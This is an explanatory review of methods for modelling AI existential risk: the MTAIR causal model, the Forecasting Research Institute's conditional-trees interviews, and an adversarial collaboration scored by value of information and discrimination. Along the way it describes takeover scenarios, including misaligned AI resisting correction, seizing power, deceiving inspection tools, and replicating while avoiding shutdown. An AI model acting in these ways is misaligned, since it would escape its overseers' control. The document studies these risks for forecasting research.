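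The model represents safety research as "reduction factors", which act on other nodes. For example, suppose the overseers notice the danger with probability 0.75 and then coordinate to stop with probability 0.8. They stop the system with probability 0.6, so they fail to stop it with probability 0.4, the figure in the table. If better tools for inspecting AI halve the chance of missing the danger, from 0.25 to 0.125, the module's output falls from 9 to 6.75 percent. The team also allows for the opposite effect, since a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools. If the tools doubled the chance of missing the danger, the output would rise to 13.5 percent.

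The module relies mostly on one paper and its companion posts. The team considered responses and other perspectives but did not model them explicitly.

### From modules to catastrophe

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the seventh post, combines the results. An unsafe mesa-optimizer makes HLMI more likely to resist correction. HLMI ends up misaligned if it arrives, nobody can correct it along the way, and nobody aligned it beforehand. With invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 for these three conditions, the chance of misaligned HLMI is 0.2.

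The next question is whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise all opposition. If a misaligned project does, the team assumes that catastrophe follows. If no project does, there are still three ways to lose control:

- AI systems gradually steer society towards poor substitutes for what people want.
- Many misaligned systems together take power from people.
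- Competition between people who use AI destroys most of what they value, even if the AI does what its users ask.

Suppose the chance of a decisive advantage is 0.5, whether or not HLMI is misaligned. The first kind of catastrophe then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Suppose also that, without such an advantage, misaligned AI leads to the gradual failure with probability 0.4. That adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, for a total of 0.14. If governments could prevent any project from gaining a decisive advantage, the total would fall only to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, because the gradual failure would become more likely, an effect that a list of separate risks would not show.

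The model also includes misuse, which readers had said was missing from the 2019 diagram. The leading project can cause a catastrophe because the people running it have bad aims, even if their AI is aligned. But the team concedes that the model's logic is too binary. It ignores possible recovery from a temporary loss of control. It also cannot represent a world with both aligned and misaligned systems, which seems a serious omission if aligned systems could help contain the others.

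### The plan for asking experts

The MTAIR team thought it would be a mistake to start by collecting numbers. If researchers define "mesa-optimizer" differently, they will be estimating the probabilities of different things. The team would also have trouble choosing whom to ask. People who do not already worry about mesa-optimizers may not understand the question well enough to answer, but leaving them out would bias the result. The team decided to choose experts separately for each question. AI safety researchers would help with definitions, while machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists might suit other questions. The team also considered asking people with good forecasting records to estimate some of the probabilities, since an expert who proposes a useful model may not be good at prediction.

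The team adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology, for opinions that did not fit the model. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the groups aloud. They can add missing terms or put copies of a card in several groups. The interviewer asks how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. This gives experts much more freedom than a finished diagram, although the interviewer still chooses the first set of cards. The team had not found a way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussion.

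The team planned to collect numerical estimates later, along with a measure of each expert's confidence. An expert's answer could also change the map. For example, if an expert said that the rate of hardware improvement would depend on whether AI speeds up the economy, the team could add that dependency. They planned to run the model on the answers of selected experts or on a weighted average. They hoped to give suitable weight to the views of leading researchers, but did not give a formula for doing so.

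The team planned to treat doubt about the structure as one of several "meta-uncertainties" that would lower confidence in the model's output. Others were the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility of risks nobody has thought of. They had not decided how to represent these uncertainties mathematically.

### The numbers came from another study

When the team described this plan, they had tested pile sorting among themselves but not with outside experts. The elicitation they did carry out was less formal. Several researchers had commented on drafts, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the index to the posts, describes readers' feedback as a form of expert elicitation. Englander wrote in a comment on one of the posts that the team had built a dashboard where people could enter their own numbers, but had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.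 The 2022 report describes initial software that *can* take probability estimates.

The expert probabilities in the project's work came from outside it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) uses a much simpler structure, taken from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His argument is a chain of six propositions, from whether people can build AI that plans and understands its strategic position to whether its seizure of power would destroy humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had already asked reviewers of the report for their probabilities. So Carlsmith supplied the nodes and arrows, he and the reviewers supplied the numbers, and the MTAIR researchers put them into Analytica. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15 percent, but their estimates varied very widely.

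The researchers then replaced each estimate with a range to represent doubt about the estimate itself. Carlsmith's own figure was 5 percent, but as they widened the ranges, the median result fell to about 0.75 percent. The overall probability depends on the average, however, and doubt can lower the median without changing the average. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If each probability could equally well be 0.1 or 0.9, the four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09, but their average is still 0.25. Whether doubt lowers or raises the median depends on the model's structure. If survival required several things to go right, the same doubt would raise the median chance of catastrophe.

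A later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aims to automate this kind of modelling.

### Where the researchers part ways

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the clearest picture of who disagrees with whom. It compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic:

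| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI explosively | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Abilities jump around HLMI even without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
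| Many systems have comparable power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI will eventually improve itself explosively, but disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump around HLMI. In the model, a jump probably leaves one project far ahead, which makes a decisive advantage more likely. Without a jump, the danger shifts towards a gradual loss of control involving many systems. Christiano and Hanson disagree about explosive self-improvement but agree that power will be spread out.

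That result is useful, but the MTAIR team filled in the table from its own understanding of the three men's public statements. The table also shows only parametric disagreement, since everyone gets the same four rows. Elsewhere, the model gives more detail on questions that have been debated more. The step where a mesa-optimizer's goal fits only in training has just two inputs, because the team had seen little argument about it. A widely shared mistake would therefore get very little space in the model, since few people would be arguing about it.

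Some disputes cannot be drawn as arrows on a causal map. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares three wider debates about AI risk, distinguishes disagreements about forecasts and causes from those about definitions and values. It found that the debates still stem mainly from differing forecasts and causal models, which is encouraging for anyone drawing maps. But it argues that disputes over definitions need translation or negotiation rather than more evidence, and the MTAIR team ran into several such disputes before collecting any numbers.

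### One diagram for everyone

A synthesised map can become a new fixed structure. Suppose a researcher thinks the idea of a mesa-optimizer is confused, but expects HLMI to be just as dangerous for another reason. In the module above, she could enter 0.1 for the first step instead of 0.5, and the output would fall from 9 to 1.8 percent. Unless another module contained her reason, the model would understate her concern, just as the form with one route understated expert B's.

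Something like this happened with Carlsmith's chain, when some reviewers were reluctant to accept his way of dividing up the problem. Their results appear as "Null" in the 2023 software, so the people with the strongest structural objections contribute nothing to the median. When Sammy Martin of the MTAIR team discussed the model at a workshop, several participants wanted to split the third proposition in two. Others thought that a trillion dollars of damage, which the chain treats as a stage on the way to takeover, fitted badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

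The project had several replies. From the beginning, the team expected readers to disagree and asked them to report missing cruxes. Pile sorting was meant to find structural disagreements before anyone collected numbers. The meta-uncertainties would lower confidence in the model but would not add a missing route to it. The most convincing reply, from the 2023 article, is to build several conflicting models and treat them as competing experts. A user could then give some weight to each without merging the maps.

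That would meet much of the objection if people who disagree about the structure build the different models. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values in them as contested. But the 2023 software contains only one detailed model, Carlsmith's, alongside broad considerations such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been right. Users who reject his chain can give it less weight, but they cannot replace it with their own without rebuilding the model.

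## Conditional trees built in 24 expert interviews

Reviewers who rejected Carlsmith's chain had no way to submit their own. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tried a format that specified far less in advance. Its researchers fixed the final outcome and asked each expert which events along the way would change their mind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

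The outcome, which FRI calls the ultimate question, was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000 people, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. FRI illustrates conditional trees with a made-up medical example, in which learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the chance that they have an infection, and then learning that they were exposed to it multiplies that chance by 3.5.

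FRI mainly wanted better forecasting questions. Most research on forecasting had been about who predicts well, and much less had been about which questions those people should spend time on. So the team used the trees to get questions from experts, and later split the trees up.

### A worried sample

FRI found its 21 experts through its funders and its own contacts. Thirteen worked directly on AI risk, in technical safety or governance, and most of the rest worked in a related field such as machine learning and had spoken publicly about the risk. The team had hoped for a mix of views on how likely extinction was and on whether advanced AI would arrive within 30 years, but 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent. The median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had put it at 3 percent.

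To add some sceptics, the team interviewed three superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events in many fields. All three put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a test of the method did not need a representative sample, which is fair if the aim is to see whether interviews yield good questions. But most of the questions come from people who already expect trouble from AI, and someone who thinks AI will probably be fine might have named events that none of them considered.

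### One hour and one path

Three FRI researchers conducted the one-to-one interviews, which each lasted about an hour. The interviewer first took ten minutes or less to explain the exercise, showing a picture of a conditional tree, saying that each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, and mentioning a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions. The expert then gave a probability of extinction by 2100 and sometimes described the main forces behind it.

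The interviewer and expert spent most of the hour on the events. For each date, the expert brainstormed events that could happen by then and would raise their estimate the most. They picked the best one or combined several, added detail, and said what their estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer drew the growing tree on a shared screen. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these were too late for experts who expected advanced AI soon, so the interviewers began asking each expert to propose their own.

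A two-letter code in the report links each question to its interviewee, which makes it possible to put the trees back together. Three of them ran like this:

| Interviewee | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX | AI locks many people out of an important administrative system, and the response is inadequate | AI systems that control physical equipment cause deaths, and the response is inadequate | No aligned AGI exists |
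| JC | The US elects a president with extreme conspiracy beliefs | Someone creates a biological agent that could cause extinction | A war involves an extremely dangerous biological agent |
| MQ | Debate and regulation of AI make no progress | A single AI dominates the news | Most people communicate mainly with one AI |

JC's path begins with an election, and MQ's involves no sudden disaster. Researchers writing one form for all the experts would probably have included neither path, which is a good reason to ask experts for their own.

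The interviewees chose these events and supplied the probabilities, but the interview format determined most of the arrows between them. By default, each interview traced a single path of increasingly strong warning signs. An expert who saw two independent routes to catastrophe, like expert B in the earlier example, would have had to leave one out or combine both into one event. If someone began with a very high estimate, the interviewer might ask for reassuring events instead, but nobody had time to draw both kinds of path.

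The links also did not have to be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. One expert named the possibility that revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years until 2030. High revenue could increase the danger by paying for faster development, or it could just be a sign that AI is advancing quickly. The tree looks the same either way, so like some arrows in the MTAIR model, it does not show whether slower revenue growth would reduce the danger.

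The interviewers had trouble fitting everything into an hour. Experts tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events, and a few, mostly older professors, would not follow the format, which made their answers hard to use. The team also regretted not asking how likely each event was. It had each expert's estimate of the probability of extinction before and after the event, but without the event's own probability it could not calculate how much the expert expected to learn.

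Several experts said the interview made them think in new ways, so they may not have considered some of the events on their trees before. The prize may also have shaped the trees, since it rewarded high-scoring questions rather than faithful accounts of the experts' views.

### From a prompt to a question with an answer

An event such as "major progress in understanding AI systems" is too vague to forecast, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. Eight FRI staff members turned the experts' prompts into questions with precise conditions. One person drafted several versions from the interview notes, the others commented, and the interviewer made the final decision. The staff tried to keep each expert's meaning, but they also moved thresholds and removed conditions when one answer to a question seemed too certain.

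The finished question for CX's 2030 event lists five ways AI systems could lock people out, any one of which would count. For example, AI could keep 1 percent of a country's people from much of their money for a year, or stop 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. CX had also said that the response would be inadequate, but the finished question omits this.

Removing the condition about the response could easily change the answer, because each rater then had to guess what would follow the warning. Two people who feared AI equally could have moved their estimates in opposite directions. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction much more likely after such a warning, when it might also frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that only four to six experts had rated each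 question, and that they might not expect this kind of harm to prompt a useful response. It added that concerned participants in a related project thought escalating disasters with many deaths would make extinction less likely.

The study's total of 75 questions includes about 15 that staff never finished, according to the appendix. Staff left three of these unfinished because they were too similar to other questions.

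### What an answer is worth

FRI ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about the ultimate question. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would transform the person's view but will almost certainly never happen, or about a likely event that would barely change their view. In economics, the term usually means how much the answer would improve a decision. FRI's version measures only the change in belief, so a question can score highly even if its answer wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

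Call the ultimate question U and the earlier event C. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives U a probability of 0.10 and C a probability of 0.4, and would raise U to 0.19 if C happened. The probability of U if C does not happen then follows, because the two cases have to average to 0.10:

(0.10 − 0.4 × 0.19) / 0.6 = 0.04

The next step is to measure uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

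H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a certainty has none.

| | Probability of U | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| If C happens | 0.19 | 0.701 |
| If C does not happen | 0.04 | 0.242 |

After learning the answer to C, the expert expects to have 0.4 × 0.701 + 0.6 × 0.242 = 0.426 bits of uncertainty about U left. The answer therefore removes about 0.043 bits on average, which is the VOI. Dividing this by the original 0.469 bits gives the percentage of maximum VOI, which is about 9 percent here and would be 100 percent if the answer settled U completely.

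McCaslin and colleagues reach the same figure by another route. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the expert's belief after each answer with their belief now:

D = P(U|C) × log₂[P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not U|C) × log₂[P(not U|C) / P(not U)]

This gives 0.053 bits if C happens. If C does not happen, the same formula with "not C" gives 0.037 bits. Weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, they average 0.043 again. The report's technical appendix makes a harmless error when it adds that the divergence for a "yes" equals the uncertainty that answer removes. In the example, a "yes" *increases* the uncertainty from 0.469 to 0.701 bits, because 0.19 is closer to an even chance than 0.10. The two measures match only when averaged over both answers.

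*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (Hickman and Agrawal, 2025), a later article by one of the study's co-authors and a collaborator, gives the calculation as code. The code uses base-10 logarithms, although its notes give the unit as bits, so it would return 0.013 for the example instead of 0.043. The percentage is the same as long as the VOI and the maximum use the same base.

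The percentage matters because people who are nearly certain have little uncertainty left to reduce. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty in total. If questions were scored in bits, almost all of them would look useless for that person compared with someone who says 10 percent.

### One minute per question

Careful ratings of all 75 questions would have taken too long, so FRI filtered them first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. FRI also asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew concerned experts well to answer as they thought those experts would.

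The stand-ins were poor at predicting which questions the experts would find informative. Among the questions due by 2030, those the stand-ins favored tended to be less informative to the actual experts. To check the filter, the team had also picked two questions at random from the lower half of both groups' ratings. One of these, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the 2030 questions when the experts rated it. The filter probably removed other questions that the experts would have valued.

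The main survey used eleven questions from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The eight superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each question. FRI also recruited 11 concerned experts from a list of candidates for another project, but they had less time, so each received three or six random questions. On average, these experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8 percent and the superforecasters at 0.25 percent. In a later survey, the superforecasters received eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the filter had removed.

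These are some of the results, as average percentages of maximum VOI:

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34 | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or similar, by 2030 | Interview | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, to 2030 | Interview | 1.68 | 0.64 |
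| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interview | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | Interview | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | Interview | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interview | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| AI passes a strict Turing test by 2030 | Metaculus | 0.27 | 0.15 |
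| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam by 2040 | Metaculus | 0.14 | 4.19 |
| AI buys goods on its own, by 2030 | Interview, picked at random | 0.02 | 0.98 |

### Against the questions people already answer

FRI compared the 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, such as whether AI will generate a full-length film from a prompt and whether a language model will beat a top chess grandmaster. Nine of the interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

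McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the interview questions could be expected to have some advantage, because people on these sites choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves. Filtering also helped, since the same eight superforecasters had rated the interview questions in the first round, while FRI chose the platform questions for popularity. The two interview questions picked at random from the low-rated half scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, averaging 0.14, compared with an average of 0.12 for the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but these scores suggest that much of the benefit came from choosing carefully among the experts' ideas.

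A single person can also change these averages a lot. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5 percent chance that AI would lock people out on the scale described, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it did. The formula gives 25 percent for this person, which matches the figure in the report. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent on the same question. If the eighth had answered like them, the average for the seven interview questions due by 2030 would have fallen from about 1.2 percent to about 0.8 percent. That is still roughly six times the platform average, so one unusual forecaster does not explain the whole result.

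The comparison used only the superforecasters' ratings, although the questions came mainly from experts. The experts rated just two platform questions. In their ratings, one of these, on whether AI will match graduate students by 2040, scored 4.19 percent, higher than any interview question due by 2030.

The answer to an average interview question resolving by 2030 would remove only about 1.2 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and about 0.6 percent of a concerned expert's. The experts expected to learn much more from questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, whose answers would remove an average of 5.9 percent (p = 0.043 for the difference). Events before 2030 will probably not settle the argument between concerned experts and sceptics.

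The interviews did bring up subjects that the platforms had neglected. FRI sorted both sets of questions by topic:

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and investment in AI | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

Fifteen of the 21 experts named events directly about alignment, and ten named concrete harms. One team member compared 31 alignment prompts with the platform questions and judged that those questions wholly or mostly covered only two. For example, the platforms had almost nothing on what AI developers think of safety work. Experts also tended to combine conditions, such as a disaster *and* a weak political response, while most platform questions covered a single theme. These are one person's judgments, but they agree with the topic counts.

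### "No aligned AGI"

The largest gap between the two groups was on CX's last event, that no aligned AGI exists by 2070. It scored nearly 15 percent with the concerned experts and 0.37 percent with the superforecasters.

The finished question is more complicated than its title. The answer is "yes" unless some AI system meets all four conditions: a high score on a broad test of knowledge, a high score on a programming test, good results on alignment tests chosen by a panel, and confidence among leading safety researchers that it is truly aligned. So a "yes" could mean that AI never became capable enough, that capable AI exists but is misaligned, or that capable AI is aligned but researchers are not sure.

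After a "yes", the superforecasters on average multiplied their estimate of extinction by 0.8, while the experts multiplied theirs by 1.5. FRI suggests that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. If the experts expected AGI well before 2070, a "yes" would mostly mean to them that people had built it and failed to align it. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive, which the question does not measure separately. A map with separate nodes for the arrival of AGI and its alignment would show which of the two they disagree about.

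The 15 percent score also needs some care. The experts gave a "yes" a 46 percent chance on average. With that figure, their factor of 1.5 and an average extinction estimate of 17 percent, the formula gives only about 5 percent. The 15 percent is an average of six individual scores, so one or more of those must have been much higher.

The rankings are also fragile because so few people took part. Within each group, no difference between two questions was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The results the two groups shared may be more reliable, but that is also uncertain. Three questions ranked in the top half for both groups: AI locking people out, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and high spending with little political attention to safety.

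### New trees from old questions

FRI built new trees for each group from highly rated questions in different interview trees, rather than merging all 24.

The team chose four yes-or-no questions for the superforecasters, covering the pathogens, AI locking people out, AI killing over a million people, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the chance of extinction in each. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

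To pool the answers, FRI averaged the probabilities of each combination and, separately, the probabilities of extinction given that combination. This can make the group's overall probability of extinction higher than any member's. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 0.5 probability of happening and a 0.02 probability of causing extinction if it does, while another gives 0.1 and 0.1. Neither expects extinction without the disaster, so both put the overall probability of extinction at 0.01. But the averages are 0.3 and 0.06, which multiply to 0.018.

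The study's combined tree has a 0.94 percent chance of extinction, up from 0.25 percent in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues note that two superforecasters had become more worried since then, one of them moving from 1 to 4.2 percent. But on the report's figures, those two changes would bring the average of the seven people's estimates to at most about 0.8 percent, so the method of averaging probably added the rest.

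Each expert had answered a different set of questions, so FRI drew three events side by side instead of building a full tree for the experts. It multiplied the whole group's average estimate of extinction risk by each event's average factor. For example, the diagram shows extinction becoming 1.9 times as likely if AI locks people out by 2030, but it doesn't show how that event would affect the later ones.

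CX supplied the question that both groups rated highest for 2030, and also each group's top-rated question for the later period (the million deaths for the superforecasters, "no aligned AGI" for the experts). The superforecasters' 16 combinations include CX's first two events, but nobody in the surveys rated all three together. It would have been interesting to know how much learning that there was no aligned AGI would still change the forecast of someone who already knew about the first two.

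### The same people two months later

FRI had quick ratings from the superforecasters, made during the filter, and careful ones made about two months later. For the questions due by 2030, the VOI scores from the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The question on deep learning revenue scored zero on everyone's quick answers but ranked second in the careful round. The person at 25 percent on AI locking people out in the careful round had been at 1.8 percent in the quick round.

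More time to think explains some of this, and staff had rewritten a few questions, including the one on pathogens. The later questions also had a higher correlation, 0.99, but much of that was due to a few very high scores. For the four later questions that scored below 1 percent in both rounds, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. So the filter was unreliable, and at least some of the beliefs it measured were not settled.

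Conditional forecasts seem hard in general. Many participants first gave answers that contradicted each other, such as a 1 percent chance of extinction overall but a 20 percent chance of an event that would make extinction 10 percent likely, which alone implies a 2 percent chance of extinction. The survey software asked people to revise such answers. Hickman and Agrawal prefer to treat the contradiction as useful, since it may show that thinking about the event changed someone's mind. In their example, a person's estimate rises from 10 to 13 percent after considering one related event.

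Nobody knows whether people can predict how they would react to future events. There is little evidence on the accuracy of conditional forecasts, and most studies of forecasting cover periods of less than two years. A high VOI score therefore means only that people expect to learn a lot from an answer.

### Hours of work

The interviews took about 24 hours of participants' time, compared with 240 to 320 hours of expert time for a scenario network workshop. FRI's staff did much of the remaining work, writing and reviewing the questions. At the suggested pace, the superforecasters would have needed a total of about 10 hours for the filter and another 35 for the main survey, not counting the extra platform questions and the 16 combinations. FRI paid participants for completing surveys, in addition to the $1,000 prize for interviewees.

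Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. Each rating meant reading a page of conditions and giving two probabilities, and experts have less practice at this than superforecasters. This is a serious problem for the method because the ratings show which parts of a map matter. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each lead to only one or two finished questions, and perhaps using language models or crowds for some of the writing and filtering.

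A very small test gives a little evidence that a model could help. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Hickman and Agrawal asked half the people in the room to write questions that would help predict the share of married couples who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these alongside questions from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which came from the model. On average, the model's questions scored higher. But even a model that writes good questions would not show which ones a particular expert has in mind.

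### Waiting for answers

FRI put the ultimate question and four of the best-rated events online in August 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series also asks how likely extinction would be with and without each event. The report had raised the concern that such technical questions would attract few people, and so far few have answered them. By October 2025, 76 people had answered the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), and put the chance at 2 percent. By January 2025, 16 people had answered Metaculus' question about AI locking people out, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and put the chance at 7.9 percent. The study's superforecasters had put it at 16 percent and its experts at 37 percent. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which asks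 for the chance of extinction with and without each event, had two traders.

One of the four questions also changed when it was posted on Metaculus. In the study, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance that AI would kill over a million people *and* the world would respond inadequately. The Metaculus version, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), assumes that the deaths happen and covers only whether the response would be inadequate. Metaculus forecasters put that at 69 percent in December 2024. Because the questions differ, the higher figure is not evidence that they were more worried than the superforecasters.

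None of the four has a deadline before 2030, when FRI suggests asking participants again to see whether they changed their minds as predicted. The question with the earliest deadline in the full set, 2026, came from an expert's prompt about AI systems helping to develop AI systems, which is now routine. The finished question instead requires two of three things: AI-written review articles in well-ranked journals, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which most leading mechanical engineers say they could not do their research without AI. To settle it, someone would have to check the articles and apps, and perhaps run the survey.

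Another question, on deceptive AI, already seems to have an answer. It counts as a "yes" if a leading AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI reported such behaviour in a small share of GPT-5's answers when it released the model in August 2025. The superforecasters had given the event a 32 percent chance by 2030 and on average expected it to make them 3.2 times as worried about extinction. The experts had given it a 66 percent chance and expected it to hardly change how worried they were. FRI could now ask both groups whether their estimates changed as they expected. Some may have pictured something worse, though, because the report's short summary of the question describes a costly incident, while the full conditions also accept a company's own report of deception that did no damage.

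## Two camps forecasting on the same cruxes

In the interviews that McCaslin and colleagues describe, each expert followed a different path, so FRI could not use the interviews to find exactly where two experts' views diverged. In April and May 2023, while that project was still running, FRI brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for a separate project. They proposed cruxes and then forecast on a common list. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In such a collaboration, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

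The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

### Eight weeks of discussion

FRI had seen the same disagreement in a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there did not materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected the two sides had not engaged with each other enough.

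For the new project, FRI invited 11 sceptics whose tournament forecasts had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

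The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI's staff chose the most promising and turned them into 37 questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. So participants proposed many of the map's nodes and supplied its probabilities, but the format set the arrows, which ran from each crux directly to the ultimate question and never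 between cruxes.

| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Small shifts like this are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

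### How much closer an answer would bring two people

VOI measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. FRI added value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. A question with positive VOD is a convergent crux, while one with negative VOD is a divergent crux, meaning the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

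Suppose Alice puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 if AGI arrives by then and 0.05 if it does not. Alice's overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.41 and Bob's is 0.14. They would agree once they learned whether AGI had arrived by 2050, whatever the answer, so that question is a perfect convergent crux.

Real cruxes are less tidy, so FRI needs a measure of disagreement. For two probabilities p and q, its measure works out as:

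D = (p − q) × [log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) − log₁₀(q / (1 − q))]

D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from p to q and from q to p. Because it uses logarithms, the gap between 0.1 and 1 percent counts for much more than the gap between 20 and 20.9 percent. VOD is the current D minus the average D after the answer is known.

The best convergent crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild. The forecasts of one pair, under the aliases Yael and Blake, show how the calculation works:

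| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake gave it 15 percent. FRI combines such figures by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2 percent. The average D afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.467, so the VOD is about 0.026, or roughly 5 percent of their current disagreement.

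Rosenberg and colleagues say the crux would close 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between Yael and Blake. They get 1.2 by applying the logarithmic share to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of only about one point.

The result also depends on whose forecast of the crux is better. If the chance of a "yes" is 31.5 percent, as Yael forecasts, the average D would be 0.494 and the two would come no closer. If it is 15 percent, as Blake forecasts, the average D would be 0.445, a fall of almost 10 percent. People with consistent forecasts cannot expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, and Blake's estimate barely moves either way, so the expected convergence comes almost entirely from the possibility that Yael has overestimated the chance of a "yes".

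### Whose change of mind matters

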